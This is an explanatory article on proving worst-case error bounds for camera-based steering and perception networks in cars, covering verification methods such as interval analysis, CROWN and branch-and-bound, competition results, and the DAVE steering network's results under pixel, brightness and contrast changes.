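# Worst-case steering and perception error bounds for autonomous driving networks

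## What a worst-case error bound says about a network and about the car

Some cars steer with the help of a neural network, a large formula with trained weights that turns a camera image into a number. The number may be a steering command or an estimate, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Engineers mostly judge such a network by driving it, on the road or in a simulator, and counting how often it fails. A worst-case error bound is instead a proven limit on how far any image in a mathematically defined set of altered images can move the network's output. The set might contain every image that differs from a given camera frame by at most two grey levels per pixel. The proof covers all of them, including images that nobody has photographed or rendered.

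Interest in such proofs began with adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network err. Bad weather is a more ordinary reason to want such proofs. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into how Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD copes with reduced visibility, and its file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and requested more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. The suspected defect is that the system fails to detect the degraded view and warn the driver in time. Test drives sample fog and glare at a few strengths, but a bound could in principle cover every strength in between.

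### Two kinds of driving network

The simplest design uses one network for everything. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 250,000 parameters to map the pixels of one front camera straight to a steering command. Using about 72 hours of recorded human driving, they adjusted the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. The output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. This value doesn't depend on the car's geometry, and it passes smoothly through zero on a straight road, where r is infinite. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. The mean squared difference and the 98% are both averages, so neither limits the error that a single bad image could cause.

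In the other design, the network only measures. *DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) mapped each image to a few indicators about the road and the traffic, which a simple controller used to drive the car. Commercial lane-centring systems divide the work in a similar way. In OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system described in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a network detects the lane lines, ordinary software plots a path down the middle, a controller computes the steering angle, and the steering hardware applies it at a limited rate.

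For a steering network, the bound is in degrees or inverse turning radius (1/r), and the analyst can put it straight into a model of the car's motion. For an estimating network, the bound is in metres or radians, and its effect on the car depends on the controller. If the lane-offset estimate is wrong by a constant 0.1 m, a well-behaved controller steers until the *estimated* offset is zero, so the car settles 0.1 m off centre. An uncorrected constant error in the steering angle instead carries the car further and further from the centre.

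### Worst-case deviation and the disturbance set

Write f for the network, x for an undisturbed image and S(x) for the disturbance set, meaning all the altered versions of x that the analyst wants to cover. The worst-case deviation is the largest change in output that any of them can cause:

D(x) = max |f(x′) − f(x)|, taken over every x′ in S(x)

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, state the problem as finding the smallest and largest output over a ball around one image. These two outputs determine D(x), which is the distance from f(x) to whichever is further away.

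The meaning of the bound depends on the choice of S(x). The most common choice, called an L∞ ball, lets each pixel change independently by up to ε in either direction. It suits sensor noise and faint tampering. Another choice limits the total change across the image, measured either as the sum of absolute changes (L1) or as the square root of the sum of squared changes (L2). An L1 limit of 100 grey levels allows one pixel to change by 100 or a hundred pixels to change by one each, so it includes large changes to a few pixels that a small ε excludes.

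A brightness set adds the same amount to every pixel and a contrast set multiplies every pixel by the same factor, so each has only one free number, whereas a pixel-wise set has one per pixel. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) ran L∞, L1, brightness and contrast checks on a steering network modelled on the Nvidia design. The network had 30,000 input values, so the L∞ and L1 sets each had 30,000 free numbers.

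Weather fits into one number too, at a price. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, rendered the same view twice in a simulator, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog, and then covered every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The image is clear at s = 0 and has full-strength fog at s = 1. The set is a straight line through image space. It contains no patchy fog, and an equal blend of a clear frame and a night frame does not necessarily look like dusk.

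For a pixel-wise set to contain the night image, ε would have to match the largest change at any pixel, and the set would then also contain vast numbers of images resembling static that no camera could produce. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that an engineer can learn nothing about driving at night from a bound over such a set. Parameshwaran and Wang instead train a second network to generate road images from a short list of numbers, using examples with altered brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur, and they let those numbers vary. Their guarantee covers the images that the second network can generate, so any doubt about how well it reproduces real roads also applies to the guarantee.

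### Attacks give a lower limit, proofs an upper one

Nobody can compute D(x) exactly over a rich disturbance set for a network of useful size. These networks consist mostly of ReLU neurons, each of which applies the function max(0, z), and the worst-case computation time for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Analysts therefore bound D(x) from below with attacks and from above with proofs. An attack searches the disturbance set for a damaging image. Any deviation it finds is real, so the true worst case is at least that large. A proof gives a certified bound, which the true worst case cannot exceed. The usual proof methods replace the network with a simpler, more permissive description, so the bound may be well above the true worst case, and the excess is called the bound's looseness.

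A toy network from Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b)  
h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5a)  
output = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

At a = b = 0, the output is 0. If each input can move by up to 0.1, an attack that tries only the four corners of that range finds a maximum of 0.1, at a = b = 0.1. The true maximum is 0.125, at a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, which the attack misses because that point is not a corner. The attack's result is therefore a valid lower bound on the worst case, and two quick proof methods in the paper give valid upper bounds of 0.144 and 0.15.

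The same paper compares its certified bounds with exact values where these could be computed, and with attack results where they could not. The gap widens as the networks get larger. The small networks predict fuel consumption, and the large one recognizes handwritten digits.

| Hidden neurons | Largest deviation found by attack | Exact worst case | Certified bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
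| 8 | – | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 1.13 |
| 32 | – | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | 1.40 |
| 64 | 0.0452 | no answer within 24 hours | 0.0731 | at most 1.62 |
| 5,824 | 0.519 | out of reach | 1.521 | at most 2.93 |

In the last row, the true worst-case deviation is between 0.519 and 1.521. The network passes if the application tolerates a deviation of 2. It fails if the application tolerates only 0.4, because the attack already produced a larger deviation. If the application tolerates 1, the bounds are too far apart to tell whether the network passes.

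So "not certified" may mean that the network is dangerous or only that the bound is loose, and good reporting distinguishes the two. The 2018 checker by Wang, Pei and colleagues returns one of three verdicts: safe, violated (with an actual image as evidence) or timeout. For one of their digit-reading networks, 137 of 500 checks timed out. The result can depend as much on the amount of computing as on the network. Ghalan and colleagues bound the output by dividing the range of fog or darkness into pieces and taking the worst piece. With four pieces, one of their bounds was 1.07 times the tolerance, and they chose sixteen for the study. Exceeding the tolerance by 7% with only four pieces is weak evidence against a network.

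### One image, every image, and the right answer

D(x) is defined for a single image, so a bound on it is local. A global bound covers every image in a declared input domain. Whenever two images in that domain differ by no more than the permitted disturbance, their outputs differ by no more than the bound. In the toy network, the local worst case around zero is 0.125, but moving from a = b = 0.5 to a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.7. That change of 0.2 is the largest the permitted disturbance can cause anywhere when both inputs range from −1 to 1.

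Local bounds vary widely from image to image. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) computed them on 100 images for a small network that labels digits odd or even. The upper bounds averaged 0.11, and the largest was 0.29. A car's camera never captures the same image twice, so local bounds on recorded frames are only a sample and guarantee nothing about the next frame. Computing a new local bound for each frame while driving is generally too slow, and a proof about the next three seconds needs bounds for images that do not exist yet. A global bound solves both problems, but it takes far more computation, is usually larger, and no longer holds once the camera produces an image outside the declared domain.

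Neither kind of bound compares the output with the right answer. The reference in D(x) is f(x), the network's own output on the undisturbed image. A network that always commands "straight ahead" has a worst-case deviation of exactly zero, and it leaves the road at the first bend. To cover this, write y for the correct command or the true state, and split the total error:

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |f(x′) − f(x)|

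The first term on the right is the nominal error, and the second is the deviation under disturbance. Nominal error can be the larger of the two. In a car-following system that Wang, Huang and Zhu certified in 2022, it contributed 0.073 to the distance error, and the certified deviation contributed 0.057. Nominal error is also usually the weaker part of the argument, because engineers measure it on a dataset instead of proving a bound on it. Some analysts avoid separating the two terms by bounding the error against the true position directly, which requires a mathematical model of how each position produces an image.

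### From a steering error to a lane position

Suppose an analyst has certified that no image in the disturbance set changes the steering by more than one degree. Whether that bound is good enough depends on how much room the car has and how long the error lasts.

The room on either side of a centred car is half the lane width minus half the car's width. Ghalan and colleagues used a 3.5 m lane and a car 2.164 m wide including mirrors, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. Sato and colleagues used representative US figures and got 0.735 m on a highway and 0.285 m on a local road.

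The usual link from steering to position is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it assumes that each rolls exactly where it points. A car with speed v, wheelbase L (the distance between the axles) and front-wheel angle δ then turns at a rate of (v/L)·tan δ, or roughly vδ/L when δ is small and in radians. Ghalan and colleagues derive the sideways drift from this by integrating twice. A constant steering error d produces, after t seconds, a heading error of

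v·d·t / L

The car is now pointing slightly across the lane, so it moves sideways at v times the heading error, which is v²·d·t / L. Adding that up from 0 to T seconds gives the drift:

y ≈ v²T²d / (2L)

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a 3 m wheelbase, 0.7 m of room to the lane line and a steering error of one degree (0.01745 radians). Then v²d/(2L) is 625 × 0.01745 / 6, or about 1.82 m/s². Setting 1.82 × T² equal to 0.7 gives T ≈ 0.62 s, so the car touches the lane line after travelling about 15 m.

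Drift grows with the square of both speed and time, so a car at half the speed takes twice as long to reach the line, and an error held for twice as long causes four times the drift. For a network that outputs 1/r, the wheelbase does not matter, and an error e in 1/r gives a drift of v²T²e/2. The formula also converts a bound on single frames into a bound on drift. If the magnitude of the deviation stays below d in every frame, the disturbance cannot push the car further over T seconds than a constant error of d would.

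Several assumptions sit under the 0.62 s, and they do not all err in the same direction.

Assuming small angles is harmless in this example because the car's heading has turned by only about 5 degrees when it reaches the line. The steering angle must be that of the road wheels. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) converts between turning radius and steering angle with a steering ratio, the number of degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree the road wheels turn. With a ratio of 15, a one-degree error at the road wheels is a 15-degree error at the steering wheel, so a reader who confuses the two misjudges a bound by a factor of 15.

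Neglecting tyre slip is harder to justify. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) gives the kinematic model as valid for sideways accelerations below 0.5 µg, where µ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravity. In the example that acceleration is v²d/L, about 3.6 m/s² or 0.37 g, so the model holds only where µ exceeds roughly 0.74. Dry asphalt meets this condition, but a slippery road does not. In a bend, ordinary cornering already takes up part of the permitted acceleration, leaving less for the effect of an error. These limits are approximate. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) repeats the 0.5 µg figure and notes that, for a more detailed model with simple tyres, earlier authors put the limit at 0.4 g in one case and 0.2 g in another.

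The strongest assumption is that nothing corrects the error. A single bad frame has almost no effect. Sato and colleagues calculate that the rate limit on their steering hardware caps the shift at about 0.3 mm at 45 mph before the next frame arrives. An error has to persist over many frames to move the car noticeably. During those frames the car drifts, the camera's view shifts, and a network that is working properly steers back. This cycle, in which each steering command changes the next image, is called the closed loop. Whether it corrects the error depends on the disturbance. A flash of glare ends before the correction starts, but fog persists and can distort the correcting commands too.

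A driver may also step in, though not within 0.62 s. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports simulations with driver intervention as the only safeguard. Against attacks on the path curvature, a driver who reacted in 1.0 s prevented 77.5% of accidents, and one who took 3.5 s prevented 40%. Sato and colleagues take 2.5 s as the average reaction time. If an error went uncorrected for that long on a highway at 25 m/s, the formula would allow an error of only about 0.065 degrees, which hardly any camera network could meet. Most of the difficulty in setting a fair limit is in choosing T, or in replacing it with an analysis of the closed loop, for example by finding an invariant set, a set of vehicle states that the car never leaves once it is inside.

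Either route gives an error budget, which is the largest steering or perception error with which the vehicle still provably meets its safety requirement. If the example car reliably corrects itself within one second, its budget is 2 × 3 × 0.7 / 625 radians, or about 0.39 degrees. A published bound on the network's deviation shows that the car meets the requirement if the bound plus the network's nominal error fits within this budget. For a network with a nominal error of 0.1 degrees, a certified bound of 0.2 degrees is small enough, because the total error is at most 0.3 degrees for the images in the disturbance set. A certified bound of 3 degrees may be equally true, but it leaves the car's safety undecided.

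## How a bound is computed and why it comes out loose

Two analysts could certify 0.2 degrees and 3 degrees for the same steering network and the same disturbance set, and both could be right. The difference would come from how their methods treat the network's ReLU neurons. The toy network from the 2022 twin-network paper by Wang and colleagues is small enough to follow each method with pencil and paper:

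h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b)  
h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5a)  
output = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

Each input can range from −0.1 to 0.1, and the exact maximum of the output is 0.125. Raising a never lowers the output, so the maximum is reached at a = 0.1. Raising b then increases h₁ by half as much and leaves h₂ at zero until b reaches 0.05. Beyond that point h₂ grows twice as fast as h₁, so the output falls.

### Intervals

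The quickest method computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron from the limits of its inputs. Here a + 0.5b and b − 0.5a each lie between −0.15 and 0.15, so after the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.15. Their difference is at most 0.15 − 0, so the certified bound is 0.15, which is 20% too high.

The excess comes from combining h₁ = 0.15 with h₂ = 0, which no input produces. h₁ reaches 0.15 only at a = b = 0.1, where h₂ is 0.05. Interval analysis allows the combination because it does not account for both neurons depending on the same a and b. Neighbouring neurons in a camera network take input from overlapping patches of the same image, so impossible combinations like this arise in every layer, and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

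One remedy is to keep each neuron's formula in terms of the inputs for as long as possible. Before their ReLUs, the hidden neurons hold a + 0.5b and b − 0.5a. Subtracting the formulas gives 1.5a − 0.5b, which cannot exceed 0.2 here, whereas subtracting the intervals gives an upper limit of 0.3. A formula passes unchanged through a ReLU whose input is always positive and becomes zero if the input is always negative. If the input can have either sign, the output bends at zero, so no single linear formula describes it. In that case ReluVal, an early checker, replaced the formula with the interval from zero to the upper limit.

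### A triangle in place of each ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps more of the relationship. Suppose a neuron's input y ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it. The method drops the equation h = max(0, y) and allows any h that satisfies three linear conditions:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ y,  h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against y, these enclose a triangle whose two lower edges are the true ReLU. The triangle is tallest at y = 0, where the true output is zero and the upper edge stands at

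−l·u / (u − l)

For a range from −0.15 to 0.15, this largest gap is 0.075. A range of the same width from −0.05 to 0.25 has a largest gap of only 0.042, because the neuron is active over most of it. If the range doesn't cross zero, there is no gap, so all the method's looseness comes from neurons whose range crosses zero. Analysts call these neurons unstable.

With a triangle for each ReLU, the toy problem is linear, and a standard linear-programming solver finds the maximum. It lies at a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the same point as the true maximum. The true h₁ there is 0.125, but the triangle's upper edge allows 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.1375. The final ReLU's triangle raises the bound again to 0.5 × 0.1375 + 0.075 = 0.14375, which the paper rounds to 0.144. The second increase is avoidable because max(0, y) never falls as y rises, so the largest output is the ReLU of the largest y, or 0.1375.

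Bounds loosen quickly as disturbances grow. By the gap formula, doubling a range that is symmetric about zero doubles its gap, and a larger disturbance also gives more neurons a range that extends to both sides of zero. Depth makes the bounds looser still, because each neuron's limits l and u are themselves bounds computed from earlier layers, so an overestimate in an early layer widens the triangles in later layers. Wang and colleagues give this compounding as the reason tighter bounds on early neurons reduce the final error so much in Neurify, their 2018 checker. Neurify combines the triangle's upper edge with a parallel lower line and keeps the formulas in terms of the inputs. On average this removed about 60% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's approach.

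### Back-substitution

A linear program has to be solved again for each limit of each neuron, which takes too long for a large network. CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces the solver with substitution and works backwards from the output. In the toy network, the quantity to bound is h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ adds to it, CROWN replaces h₁ with the triangle's upper edge, 0.5(a + 0.5b) + 0.075. Since h₂ subtracts from it, CROWN needs something that h₂ never falls below, and any line s·(b − 0.5a) with slope s between 0 and 1 will do. Substituting both gives

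h₁ − h₂ ≤ (0.5 + 0.5s)·a + (0.25 − s)·b + 0.075

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, so its maximum over the permitted range needs no search. Each input contributes 0.1 times the size of its coefficient:

bound = 0.1 × (|0.5 + 0.5s| + |0.25 − s|) + 0.075

The choice of s strongly affects the bound. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, write out a commonly used version of CROWN in full. It gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is 0.5 here, and the resulting bound is 0.175, worse than the 0.15 from plain intervals. A slope of zero gives 0.15. At s = 0.25 the terms in b cancel and the bound is 0.1375, as good as the linear program with its last step corrected.

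α-CROWN, a successor, treats all these slopes as adjustable and improves them step by step by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so the search can stop at any moment and still leave a proof. For a deep network the procedure repeats layer by layer: multiply by the weights, choose an upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of its coefficient, and carry on towards the image. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

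No choice of slope brings the toy bound below 0.1375. The remaining 10% comes from the upper edge of h₁'s triangle, and removing it requires treating at least one neuron exactly.

### Exact programs and splitting

Mixed-integer programming gives every unstable neuron an on/off variable z and replaces the triangle with these conditions:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ y,  h ≤ u·z,  h ≤ y − l·(1 − z),  with z equal to 0 or 1

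If z = 1, the conditions force h to equal y, and if z = 0, they force h to be zero, so the description is exact. If the solver could also use fractions for z, the same conditions would describe the triangle again. Requiring z to be a whole number therefore makes the answer exact, but it also makes the answer slow to compute, because n unstable neurons have 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Solvers rule out most patterns in large groups without examining them one by one, but Song and colleagues cite a proof that the exact problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

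Splitting, also known as branch and bound, moves the bound toward the exact answer, and the analyst can control how much computation it uses. Splitting on h₁ gives two cases. If a + 0.5b is negative, h₁ and the output are both zero. Otherwise h₁ is exactly a + 0.5b, with no triangle, and back-substitution gives (1 + 0.5s)·a + (0.5 − s)·b. At s = 0.5 that is 1.25a, which is at most 0.125. The larger of the two bounds is 0.125, so a single split gives the exact answer.

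Splitting the inputs tightens the bound more slowly here. With plain intervals, cutting the range of b into two or four equal pieces leaves the bound at 0.15. Eight pieces lower it to 0.1375, and sixteen to about 0.131. From then on, each doubling halves the excess.

Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons depends on how many numbers are free to vary. A pixel-wise disturbance set for the steering network in the Neurify study has 30,000 free inputs, and halving each one once would produce 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces. Wang and colleagues therefore split neurons for such sets, starting with those that most influence the output, as measured by its gradient. For brightness and contrast, a single number controls all the inputs, so they bisect the inputs together. A fog blend also has one free number, so splitting it into 16 parts takes only 16 bound computations.

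Both kinds of splitting can stop early, because the worst bound among the current pieces is always a valid bound for the whole set. A run that times out can therefore still give a valid bound, if the tool reports the one it had reached.

### Comparing two copies of the network

The toy network's exact global worst case is 0.2 when a and b each range from −1 to 1. The output is steepest where both hidden neurons are active, because it equals 1.5a − 0.5b there.

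A natural way to set up the problem is to write down the network twice, feed one copy the original input and the other the disturbed input, and maximise the difference between their outputs. Solving this exactly gives 0.2. Simplifying it layer by layer gives a looser bound, because nothing after the input layer then links the two copies. Each copy's hidden neurons lie between 0 and 1.5, so each output does too, and the simplified problem allows one output to be 0 while the other is 1.5. The resulting bound of 1.5 is 7.5 times too large, and it would still be 1.5 if the permitted disturbance were zero.

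The twin-network method adds a variable at every neuron for the difference between the two copies. A ReLU can preserve or shrink this difference but never enlarge it. The inputs to h₁ differ by at most 0.15 between the copies, so h₁ also differs by at most 0.15, and the same holds for h₂. This gives a bound of 0.3 on how much h₁ − h₂ can differ between the copies, which is 1.5 times the exact value.

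Linear relaxation of the differences improves on this. Write Δ for the change from one copy to the other. If the change Δy in a neuron's input lies within ±0.15, the change in its output satisfies

0.5(Δy − 0.15) ≤ Δh ≤ 0.5(Δy + 0.15)

Taking the upper line for h₁ and the lower one for h₂ gives Δ(h₁ − h₂) ≤ 0.5(1.5Δa − 0.5Δb) + 0.15. The term in parentheses is at most 0.2, so the total is at most 0.25. Relaxing the final ReLU as well raises the bound to the published 0.275, which is 1.38 times the exact value. As in the local case, this last increase is unnecessary because 0.25 is also a valid bound on the output.

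For larger networks, Wang and colleagues work through windows of two or three layers at a time. They keep exact the neurons that could cause the largest gap if relaxed. These make up half of the neurons in the small fuel-consumption networks and 30 per layer in the digit networks. They also timed two exact methods on the fuel networks, a mixed-integer program and Reluplex (a 2017 solver for ReLU networks).

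| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Twin-network method | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 1.13 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 1.37 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 1.32 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 1.40 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at most 1.62 |
| 1,416 | – | – | 4.8 h | at most 1.67 and 1.91 |
| 3,872 | – | – | 3.3 h | at most 1.93 and 1.72 |
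| 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | at most 2.93 and 2.89 |

The digit networks in the last three rows have ten outputs each, and the paper gives figures for two of them. Doubling the network from 16 to 32 neurons made the mixed-integer program about 90 times slower, and at 64 neurons it did not finish within a day. From 64 neurons on, the ratio compares the certified bound with the best attack. The attacks started only from images in the dataset, but the bound covers the whole input domain. Part of the factor of 2.9 may therefore be damage that the attack missed rather than looseness in the bound, and no result in the paper separates the two.

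### Multiplying the layers' gains

A global bound based on Lipschitz constants takes much less computation. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. In the toy network's first layer, a change of 0.1 in both inputs changes each neuron by at most 0.15, a gain of 1.5. The second layer subtracts one neuron from the other, so its gain is 2. The product of the two gains is 3, so a disturbance of 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.3.

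The true gain is 2. The product is too large because it would be correct only if the change that the first layer magnifies most were also the worst one for the second layer. Here, h₁ moves by the full 0.15 only when a and b move in the same direction, and h₂ only when they move in opposite directions, so both cannot move that far at once. Each additional layer multiplies the bound by another such overestimate. An overestimate of 50% at each of nine layers would make the final bound 38 times too large.

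Even so, multiplying gains sometimes beats the sophisticated tools. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons against disturbances under an L2 limit, which caps the total change across the image. They measured verified accuracy, the share of test images for which a tool proves that no permitted disturbance causes a misclassification.

| Method | Verified accuracy |
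|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN, which adds splitting | 5.0% |
| BICCOS, which adds further constraints | 6.0% |
| Multiplied layer gains | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

The bound loosens when the permitted disturbances form an L2 ball, because CROWN draws its lines for a box, in which every input varies independently. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius r has corners √n·r from the centre, where n is the number of inputs, so the lines must hold for disturbances up to √n times as large as the largest permitted one. The effect is small in the toy network, which has two inputs. Its exact worst case is 0.112 over a circle of radius 0.1 and 0.125 over the surrounding square. With 30,000 inputs, the mismatch can loosen the bound by a factor of at most √n, about 173, and typically by less.

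Semidefinite programming avoids the mismatch by modelling how the neurons vary together. Its computing time grows with the cube of the network's size, and Chiu and colleagues call it prohibitive beyond about 10,000 neurons. Their method keeps CROWN's slopes but recomputes the constant term of each line for the ball itself, which adds one parameter per layer. It took 73 seconds per image, while the older tools took up to 289 seconds.

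The problem doesn't arise for a pixel-wise set, which is already a box. Chiu and colleagues cite a result that CROWN's lines are then essentially the best possible for any method that treats neurons one at a time. SDP-CROWN therefore does little to tighten a steering bound that allows each pixel to change by two grey levels. It could help with realistic image changes, which analysts often describe as an L2 ball around the inputs of an image generator.

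Lipschitz constants can also be used to bound the nominal error, which none of the other methods addresses. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, assume a limit on how fast the correct answer can change from one input to the next. The error at a new input then cannot exceed an amount that grows with the distance to the nearest training example. The guarantee is only as good as the assumed limit. Their experiments went up to 200 input dimensions. For camera frames with tens of thousands of pixels, it's hard to see how anyone could establish such a limit, and even the nearest training image may be far away, which would loosen the bound.

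### What verifiers could do in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence on current tools comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all entries on rented hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The tool has a limited time to prove that the condition holds for the whole set or find an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing.

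Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on combining back-substitution on graphics processors with splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. It optimises the slopes as α-CROWN does, and the β part adds the condition of each split, such as "this neuron's input is positive", to the substitution. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude combinations of neuron states the triangles would allow. On smaller networks it passes the tightened ranges to a mixed-integer solver. A new component in 2025 discards parts of the input set already proven safe, and its developers say this more than halved the running time on one class of control problems.

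α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines much the same ingredients. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant from Anthropic. A deliberately minimal entry that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, with no splitting at all, came ninth of thirteen.

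These rankings are limited evidence of how loose the bounds are. Most of the image questions concern classification, where a proof only has to show that the correct class keeps the highest score. If that class leads by a wide margin, a bound that is three times too large may still be enough for the proof. With steering, any looseness in the bound carries into the error budget. For several image benchmarks, the proposers also removed the cases that plain CROWN could already prove, so the share of questions solved doesn't measure performance on typical images.

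Some benchmarks have continuous outputs. The one closest to driving joins two networks. The first generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from that image. The tool must prove that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the range of requested distances. The largest version has 68 million parameters but only five free inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. Another benchmark uses the same setup for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, with four free inputs. A third tests a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components, and checks its robustness when 2 to 16 sensor readings are disturbed by 5% to 40%.

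Networks of this size are tractable because few inputs are free to vary, which keeps splitting the inputs practical. The competition also includes a classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, and some of the questions about it let every value vary. Those questions concern the class label, so they show that the tools can process a network of that size but not how tightly the tools would bound a steering angle.

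Earlier versions of the competition's standard file format could not refer to the same network twice in one question, which the twin-network comparison for global bounds requires. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, allows this. Only a few of the 2026 benchmarks depend on the new format, including one on adaptive cruise control with 50 questions, so there is little evidence yet on how the leading tools handle global bounds for camera networks.

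Rounding is a smaller concern, but it weakens the claim that a bound is proven, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers and computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a condition on one machine and satisfied it on another. When they accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, the runner-up that year, and from 2 to 20 for a tool called CORA. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. For a steering angle in degrees, discrepancies of that size hardly matter if the analyst leaves a small margin. A programming error in the verifier would matter much more. To catch such errors, one benchmark has since 2025 contained only false claims with well-hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof there is faulty.

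An analyst can get a number for an error budget from a yes/no tool by running it with different thresholds. Suppose the tool proves that the steering never deviates by more than 0.8 degrees but runs out of time at 0.6, and an attack finds a deviation of 0.5. The worst case then lies between 0.5 and 0.8 degrees, so the proven bound is at most 1.6 times the true worst case.

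## The DAVE steering network and a 30-degree tolerance

In 2018, Wang and colleagues used Neurify to check whether any permitted change to a given camera image could move a network's steering command by 30 degrees or more. They describe Neurify as the first tool to check such properties on a convolutional driving network with more than 10,000 ReLUs. Convolutional networks, the most common kind for camera images at the time, apply the same small filters across the whole image.

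DAVE is a shortened version of the Nvidia design. Its input is a 100 × 100 colour image, which gives 30,000 values. The first layer applies 24 filters, each 5 × 5 pixels, at 20 × 20 positions, so it has 9,600 neurons. The second layer has 576, the third has 100, and a single output gives the steering. The network has 10,276 ReLUs in total, but 93% of them are in the first layer, where the range of each neuron's input is still exact. The bounds can loosen over only three layers. Nvidia's original has more layers, including five convolutional ones.

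The images came from recordings that Udacity, an online-course company, released for a public competition. Wang and colleagues trained the network on 101,396 of them and picked ten others at random for the checks, allowing one hour per check on an eight-core server. "Safe" means Neurify proved the steering stays within 30 degrees of the network's own command for the original image.

| Largest change to each pixel value (grey levels) | Proved safe | Violated | Timed out |
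|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 5 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The table covers ten images, so each 10% is one image. With five of the ten safe, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the table is weak evidence of how often the network is safe on the road. The violations are firmer evidence, because for every image tested, some change of eight grey levels (about 3% of the full range) turned the steering by at least 30 degrees.

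Such a small change can cause such a large swing in steering because it alters 30,000 values at once. If each value changes by two levels in whichever direction adds to the swing, an average effect of 0.0005 degrees per level is enough to reach 30 degrees.

### Why brightness and contrast are easier

Wang and colleagues also checked the same network under changes in brightness and contrast. Brightness can rise or fall by up to the limit, and the contrast factor can take any value between 1 and the stated one.

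| Disturbance | Limit | Proved safe | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 levels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness | 70 levels | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Brightness | 80 levels | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Brightness | 90 levels | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Brightness | 100 levels | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Contrast | factor 0.2 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Contrast | factor 0.99 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
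| Contrast | factor 1.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Contrast | factor 2.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

When each pixel can change by at most 10 levels, all ten images are safe against brightness changes, but all ten fail when the pixels change independently. Both checks use the same network and limit. For each image, the brightness changes form a single line through the set of pixel-wise changes, and no change on that line causes a failure.

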